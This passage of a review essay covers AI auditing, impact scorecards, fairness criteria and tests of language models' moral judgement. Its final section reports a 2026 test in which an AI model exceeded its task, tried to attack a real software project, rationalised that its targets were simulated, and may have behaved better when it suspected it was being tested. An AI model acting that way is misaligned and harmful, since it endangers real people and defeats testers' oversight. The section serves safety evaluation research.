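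The same problem arises outside the military. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, argues that meaningful human control is a principle to guide the design of a vehicle's behaviour, not an end state. An acceptance test that a car passes once, before delivery, fits this view poorly.

### Checking again after release

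Guy Lupo, Bao Quoc Vo and Natania Locke proposed auditing AI systems continuously for ethical compliance. An ordinary audit describes a system on one date. If a bank retrains its lending software every month, an audit from last spring may describe a version no longer in use. They called their approach "risk-based", which in auditing normally means checking most closely where a failure would do most harm. For the bank, that might mean checking refused loans daily and the wording of letters occasionally.

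The European standards body ETSI has since published a similar specification. It relies on recurring measurements and evidence collected automatically from the running system, according to Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing*. It treats retraining, new data and altered settings as normal events, which suggests that continuous auditing was practical enough for standard-setters to take up.

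Continuous auditing partly answers the objection about unforeseen cases, because the auditor does not need to predict how a system will change. It can show within days that the bank has begun to refuse far more applicants from one town. However, it covers only what somebody decided to measure, so even an hourly audit can miss this problem if nobody records where applicants live. Auditing also detects harm only after the first people have suffered it, which is tolerable for a loan that the bank can reconsider but much less so for a weapon.

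Peggy Wu and her co-authors proposed arranging evaluation metrics in tiers. The programme and the table of contents of the book by Wu and colleagues give only the scheme's title, not the tiers or their users. Tiers make sense because a single score would serve people with different needs badly. An engineer needs to know which sensor failed, a commander whether to send the robot out today, and a contracting agency whether to buy fifty of them. Any tiered scheme risks losing information between levels, since a reassuring summary for the buyer can hide a serious fault that the engineer has recorded.

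### Whether people get used to it

Supervisors and auditors have to judge what is acceptable, and their standards may change. Noah Ari and colleagues asked whether people become more lenient about the use of emotion-detection technology, which infers feelings from signs such as facial expressions, once they have encountered it. Their talk, "Boiling the Frog: Ethical Leniency due to Prior Exposure to Technology", takes its name from the fable of a frog that fails to notice slowly heating water. The title implies that they found such an effect but doesn't indicate how strong it was.

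Psychology provides firmer evidence of a similar effect. In an experiment by Pillai, Fazio and Effron, 607 people received text messages over 15 days with headlines about invented corporate misconduct, with some headlines repeated many times. On day 16, the participants found the repeated behaviour less unusual and less unethical than behaviour they had not read about before, and it made them less angry, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Repeated Exposure to News Headlines Makes Behavior Seem Less Unethical*.

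Using a product is different from reading about wrongdoing, so the result does not apply directly to products. Someone who has used emotion detection for a year may worry less about it because the harms they feared never happened, which is a good reason to change their mind. A study would need to separate this kind of learning from habituation, perhaps by exposing some participants to the technology repeatedly and giving others accurate information about its errors. Until someone runs such a study, a rise in public acceptance is weak evidence that a system has become more ethical.

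### Counting the effects on people

Jenkins and his co-authors judged machine learning by the goals of the field or domain that uses it, an approach they called working "from the middle out". A principle such as "be fair" is too general to help a hospital decide what to buy, while a test designed for one eye clinic is of little use anywhere else. A domain lies between the two, and each domain provides society with a characteristic good, as medicine provides health.

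Evaluators identify a domain's goals by asking experienced practitioners what they hope to contribute and what the public expects of them. They can also consult codes of ethics and award ceremonies, where members of a profession praise what they value. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, stress that they mean the goals people aspire to, which may differ from their actual motives, such as a doctor's desire for money. The method works best when people agree on a field's purpose. It would be less useful for social media, where a company and its users may want quite different things.

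Jenkins and Nericcio built their Human Impact Scorecard on this approach. They start with a list of twelve capabilities, real freedoms that make up a good life, adapted from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen. The list includes bodily health, play and control over one's material conditions. The evaluator identifies the domain and its goals, picks the capabilities closest to those goals, and chooses a metric for each.

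In the main example, a hospital chooses between two systems that look for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in retinal scans. The relevant capabilities are a full life and bodily health. The scorecard measures the first in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. A missed case loses 2 QALYs, reduces treatment success by 12% and takes six hours of staff time. A false alarm only takes three hours of staff time.

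These figures are the same for both vendors, so the choice depends on how often each system makes each error, which the example doesn't give. Invented error rates show how the calculation would work for 1,000 scans.

| Per 1,000 scans (invented error rates) | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 80 | 30 |
| QALYs lost | 20 | 40 |
| Staff hours | 300 | 210 |

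Vendor A looks like the better choice, even though it makes 90 errors and B makes only 50, because it saves 20 QALYs for 90 extra hours of work, or four and a half hours for each year of healthy life. B would have scored higher on ordinary accuracy, which is a good argument for measuring effects on people.

The answer does depend on which harms the evaluator counts, and leaving out one plausible harm can reverse it even if every number is correct. Jenkins and Nericcio mention that false alarms lead to over-treatment, but their table counts only the harm these errors do to staff. If each needlessly treated patient lost half a QALY, the false alarms would add 40 QALYs to A's losses and 15 to B's, and B would have the smaller total loss, at 55 QALYs to A's 60.

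Some capabilities are much harder to measure than health. In another example, a government department compares two facial recognition systems for a secure building. The first saves 2.1 QALYs and the second 1.7, but people rate their discomfort about privacy at 7 out of 10 for the first and 3 for the second. Jenkins and Nericcio leave how to weigh such figures to a later stage, and accept that the final decision will always need judgement. Habituation is another difficulty, because if staff get used to the cameras, the 7 may fall to a 4 even though the system collects just as much information about them.

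The scorecard can include effects that the designers didn't foresee, if someone fills it in again after release. A broad list of capabilities at least prompts the evaluator to look beyond the obvious ones. But the total score doesn't show who is harmed. Jenkins and Nericcio list health disparities as a concern of medicine, yet their hospital table has no row for them, so Vendor A would get the same score if all ten of its missed cases came from one small group of patients.

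## What a score shows: fairness criteria and moral tests of language models

A high score on an ethics test might mean that a system reasons well, that it will act well, or only that it is good at the test. Algorithmic fairness researchers had been arguing for years about what their measures show, and Will Fleisher brought that argument to the symposium.

### Fairness criteria as evidence

Fleisher's talk was about statistical fairness criteria, which require some measure of a system's outputs or errors to be equal across social groups. Researchers have proposed more than twenty. Fleisher's later paper, *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, concentrates on two that became famous in a dispute over COMPAS, software that gives American judges a score from 1 to 10 for the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores with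 later arrest records in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants with no later arrest, black people were much more likely than white people to have received a high-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure.

ProPublica's complaint inspired a criterion called false positive rate parity. The false positive rate is the proportion of people not arrested again whom the software had flagged as high risk, and parity requires this rate to be the same in each group. The company preferred calibration by group, which requires that people with the same score be arrested again at the same rate whichever group they belong to, so that a judge can read a score of 7 the same way for everybody.

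Both requirements sound reasonable, but software can meet one and fail the other, as in this invented example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Flagged people with a later arrest | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Unflagged people with a later arrest | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (5.9%) |

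The software is calibrated because, in both groups, a person it flags has an 80% chance of another arrest and a person it doesn't flag has a 20% chance. Yet among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are more than three times as likely to have been flagged as those in group B.

Better programming would not remove the conflict. Let p be the share of a group that is later arrested and f the share that the software flags. Calibration here means that 80% of flagged people and 20% of the others are later arrested, so p = 0.8f + 0.2(1 − f), which gives f = (p − 0.2)/0.6. The false positive rate is the share of people with no later arrest who were flagged, or 0.2f/(1 − p). When p rises, f rises and 1 − p falls, so the false positive rate must go up. Since p is 50% in group A and 32% in group B, group A must have the higher false positive rate. Several researchers have proved that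 the same conflict arises in all ordinary circumstances when the groups' arrest rates differ.

If both criteria were necessary for fairness, no realistic risk score could be fair to such groups. Fleisher also collects cases in which each criterion alone gives the wrong answer. In one, a city must decide which houses to treat for lead paint. Missing a house could poison a child and treatment is cheap, so the software gives every house the maximum score. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so the same score stands for different risks and the system fails calibration, but nobody has a reasonable complaint. In another case, taken from the philosopher Benjamin Eva, a bank scores applicants by postcode to keep out black borrowers. Applicants within each postcode default at similar rates, so the score passes calibration even though the bank designed it to discriminate.

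Fleisher concludes that these criteria provide evidence of fairness but do not define it. He compares them to fingerprints on a murder weapon, which count against a suspect even though a murderer can wear gloves and an enemy can frame an innocent person. An evaluator should first work out what results a fair system would produce, given the relevant moral principles and the known facts about the people involved, and then compare the actual results. For COMPAS, he gives more weight to the unequal false positives than to the calibration, because the people wrongly flagged may spend time in jail. For a credit score that borrowers use to judge their own finances, he would expect calibration, and unequal false positives would not be a sign of unfairness if repayment rates differ between groups.

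A rival view, contextualism, treats each criterion as a strict requirement in certain contexts, such as parity for pre-trial detention. This would suit an auditor who needs a firm rule. Fleisher replies that counterexamples are easy to construct in almost any context. For instance, a school's scheme to help pupils at risk of dropping out might normally need equal false positives, but not if the school fairly directs extra money to black pupils to redress past wrongs. His reply is convincing, but under his own account a supplier with a bad result can always offer a special explanation, so the buyer would do well to write down the expected results before seeing the actual ones.

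The evidence account also explains why it can be a mistake to force a system to meet a fairness criterion. In the invented example, the software could nearly equalize the groups' false positive rates by flagging ten more people in group B who would never be arrested again, raising B's rate to 14 of 68, or 20.6%. Nobody in group A would be better off, ten people in group B would be worse off, and a flag in group B would now mean only a 53% chance of another arrest. Fleisher calls this news management, which means changing the evidence without fixing the problem.

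He does not discuss tests of moral reasoning, but his argument seems to imply that a high score is good evidence of moral reasoning only if a system that reasoned badly would probably have scored lower. By this standard, Olson's reversed labels make a pass more informative, because a system that merely copies its data would fail. A developer who trains a model on the test's own questions can raise its score without improving its moral reasoning.

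### Moral verdicts from language models in 2022

Delphi, the model from Yejin Choi's group, was the best-known system for making moral judgements when the symposium met. A user typed in a short description of an act, and Delphi judged it good, bad or a matter of discretion. It could take some account of circumstances, judging that driving a friend to the airport was good but that doing so in a stolen car was not okay. The developers had trained it on a large collection of people's judgements about everyday situations, and human raters accepted up to 92.1% of its verdicts. GPT-3, a general language model without this training, reached 52.3%.

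On Fleisher's account, 92.1% is strong evidence that Delphi could predict what raters of this kind would say, but weaker evidence of moral reasoning, since a model can learn which descriptions people dislike without learning why. The choice of raters also matters. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) cites earlier research in which Delphi's answers fitted liberal Western views and put autonomy above community and divinity.

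Much of the public criticism of Delphi concerned particular verdicts it got wrong. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, objected to the task itself and used Delphi as their main example. They wanted machine ethics to concentrate on current and near-future uses of technology, with transparency, democratic values and clear accountability. The symposium speakers who preferred to measure human supervision held a similar position. The objection is a good reason not to treat a model as a moral authority, but it is less persuasive against testing models' moral judgements, because people now ask chatbots for moral advice whether or not researchers approve, and someone should find out what advice they get.

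Rafal Rzepka's talk examined a possible improvement, which was to give a model automatically generated consequences to consider when classifying an act as ethical or unethical. Given "leaving a dog in a parked car", for instance, a program might first generate "the dog overheats" and then judge the act. Rzepka compared this method with having the model judge the act directly. Both methods were zero-shot, meaning that the model received no worked examples. AAAI's programme links to a video of the talk but gives no results. A decade earlier, in *Polarization of Consequence Expressions for an Automatic Ethical Judgment*, Rzepka and Araki had compiled a list of words for the good and bad consequences of actions, based on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of how people's moral reasoning develops in stages.

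A similar experiment from the following year suggests that the idea can work. *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) tested a model on multiple-choice questions about moral scenarios. Before seeing the answer options, the model had to pose detailed "what if" questions about each scenario, answer them, and choose among summaries of its answers. This raised accuracy by 9 to 16%. Telling the model to think step by step lowered accuracy by about 4%, so the benefit seems to come from the content of the model's reasoning and not just its length.

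Generated consequences can supply facts that a short description leaves out, such as the temperature inside a car, but they help much less when an act is wrong for reasons other than its consequences, such as breaking a promise to a person who will never find out. A classifier that relies heavily on consequences also reflects one position in an old philosophical dispute about how much they matter, so its score will partly depend on whether the people who wrote the answer key held the same position.

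### Whether models have reasons for their verdicts

Moral tests of language models have multiplied since 2022. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), a survey presented at AAAI's main conference, reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the models' moral competence. Only four date from 2022, and 34 from 2024.

| What the test does | Papers, of 69 |
|---|---|
| Asks the model for a verdict | 68 (99%) |
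| Uses a fixed set of cases | 66 (96%) |
| Compares verdicts with a reference answer | 52 (75%) |
| Asks the model to justify its verdict | 33 (48%) |
| Checks consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 (41%) |
| Assesses the quality of the reasoning | 27 (39%) |
| Checks whether the model knows when it needs more information | 3 (4%) |
| Checks whether the stated reasons really led to the verdict | 0 |

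Snoswell and colleagues mainly object that almost every test describes a case in a few sentences, with the morally relevant details already picked out. For example, an office assistant program might read 200 emails while arranging a meeting, and one of them might mention a colleague's illness. The program would have to identify the moral issue by itself, but a test that asks whether it is acceptable to reveal a colleague's illness identifies the issue for the model. Snoswell and colleagues found only one paper that gave models anything like this unsorted information.

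They also doubt that most hard moral questions have a single correct answer against which to mark a model. They would instead ask whether the model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts stay within an acceptable range, it can justify them, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. This partly solves the problem of disagreement that the symposium's call for papers left open, since people who disagree about euthanasia may still agree that certain answers about it are unreasonable. But somebody must decide where the acceptable range ends, and the fiercest moral disputes are often about that limit.

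The zero in the table's last row matters because a model's justification may have little to do with how it reached its verdict. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), Samway and colleagues compared the reasoning that models write before an answer with the explanations they give afterwards. The earlier reasoning leaned towards deontology, which judges acts by duties or rules, while the later explanations leaned towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. A tester who grades only the explanation may therefore be grading something other than the reasoning behind the answer. The shift does not prove that the explanations are false, since a person can also decide on principle and then mention the good results.

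It is easier to test whether a language model's moral answers are consistent than whether they are sincere. Oh and Demberg, at Saarland University, re-examined a 2024 study in which Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the model must choose which of two groups will die. The groups differ in features such as number, age, sex and fitness. Takemoto had concluded that the models' preferences often resembled human ones, such as saving people before pets.

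Oh and Demberg first found a flaw in how the earlier study generated its dilemmas. When the groups differed in size, "Case 1" was the option that saved more lives about 75% of the time, so a model that tended to answer "Case 1" would have appeared to favor saving more lives. They balanced the options and then posed each dilemma in 16 wordings with the same meaning. Some swapped the order of the options or changed the punctuation, and half used the labels "(A)" and "(B)" in place of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four models in this part of the study, gave the same answer to all 16 wordings in only 12.61% of dilemmas. The other three did so in 0 to 1.28%.

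To check whether the models had misunderstood the instructions, Oh and Demberg also gave them easy cases in which one option killed people and the other spared everyone. Llama 3.1 70B was right 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters. Oh and Demberg conclude that the model understood the task and failed at the moral reasoning.

This conclusion is too strong. Giving the same answer to all 16 wordings is a demanding standard, and even in the easy cases the model was right on all of them only 64.52% of the time. The researchers also ran the models with a setting that adds some randomness, so a few answers might have changed even if the wording had not. Most importantly, the model was inconsistent mainly where consistency matters least. A model that treats saving men and saving women as morally equal should have no steady preference between them. When the groups differed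 only in sex, the model's answer changed across three versions of the question in 70% of cases, close to the 75% expected from guessing, compared with 16% when the choice was between people and pets.

The study is more convincing as a warning about method, because a tester who used only one wording would have reported firm moral preferences that a change of labels could reverse. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages are no guide to current systems, but the check is easy to run and applies to any model. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* extends the comparison with human preferences to the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Human answers may be the wrong target, however. In the original experiment people preferred to save fit characters over large ones, so a model that shared this prejudice would look better aligned.

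The symposium and these later tests share a question, but there is no documented influence between them. Snoswell and colleagues discuss neither the meeting nor the book by Wu and colleagues, and Oh and Demberg's work derives from the Moral Machine through Takemoto. A 2026 benchmark has the same title as Ari and colleagues' talk, "Boiling the Frog", but the fable is well known, so the shared title is not evidence of influence. The only visible connection is personal. Fleisher thanks John Basl, one of the organisers, for comments on his paper, and Sullins, who responded to it at a philosophy conference in 2023.

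### Judging well and acting well

All these tests measure what a model says about a situation. Snoswell and colleagues distinguish understanding moral reasons from acting on them, and argue that in current language models, understanding does not predict action. An incident in the summer of 2026 illustrates this.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case it tried to attack a real software project, but the attempt did no real-world harm.

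Researchers at the institute then replayed the situation in simulation and, separately, asked the model about it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It would have scored well on a moral test made up of such questions. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in other companies' models.

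During the task, the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but Järviniemi and colleagues found that its arguments for this belief were invalid. The belief could make the attacks consistent with the model's moral judgement, since someone who thinks it wrong to hurt people can still shoot them in a video game. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The model may not have believed what it was told, so the replays do not settle whether it ignored its moral judgement or convinced itself that the judgement did not apply.

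The incident shows that a tester cannot infer a model's conduct from its moral judgement. It does not show that moral judgement never guides conduct, since it involved one kind of task, with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Testers can measure conduct directly by putting models in realistic situations and recording what they do, but this has become harder because models now often suspect that they are being tested. The newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so their restraint may be partly a response to being watched.

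Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it thinks the situation is simulated. Good behaviour under the same suspicion deserves less weight, since a model that would act badly elsewhere has a reason to behave well in a test. The institute has strengthened its controls on the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Brutzman and his colleagues applied much the same principle to robots. Supervisors who monitor a model by reading its reasoning now have the further difficulty that it may contain a plausible but invalid argument that nobody real will get hurt.
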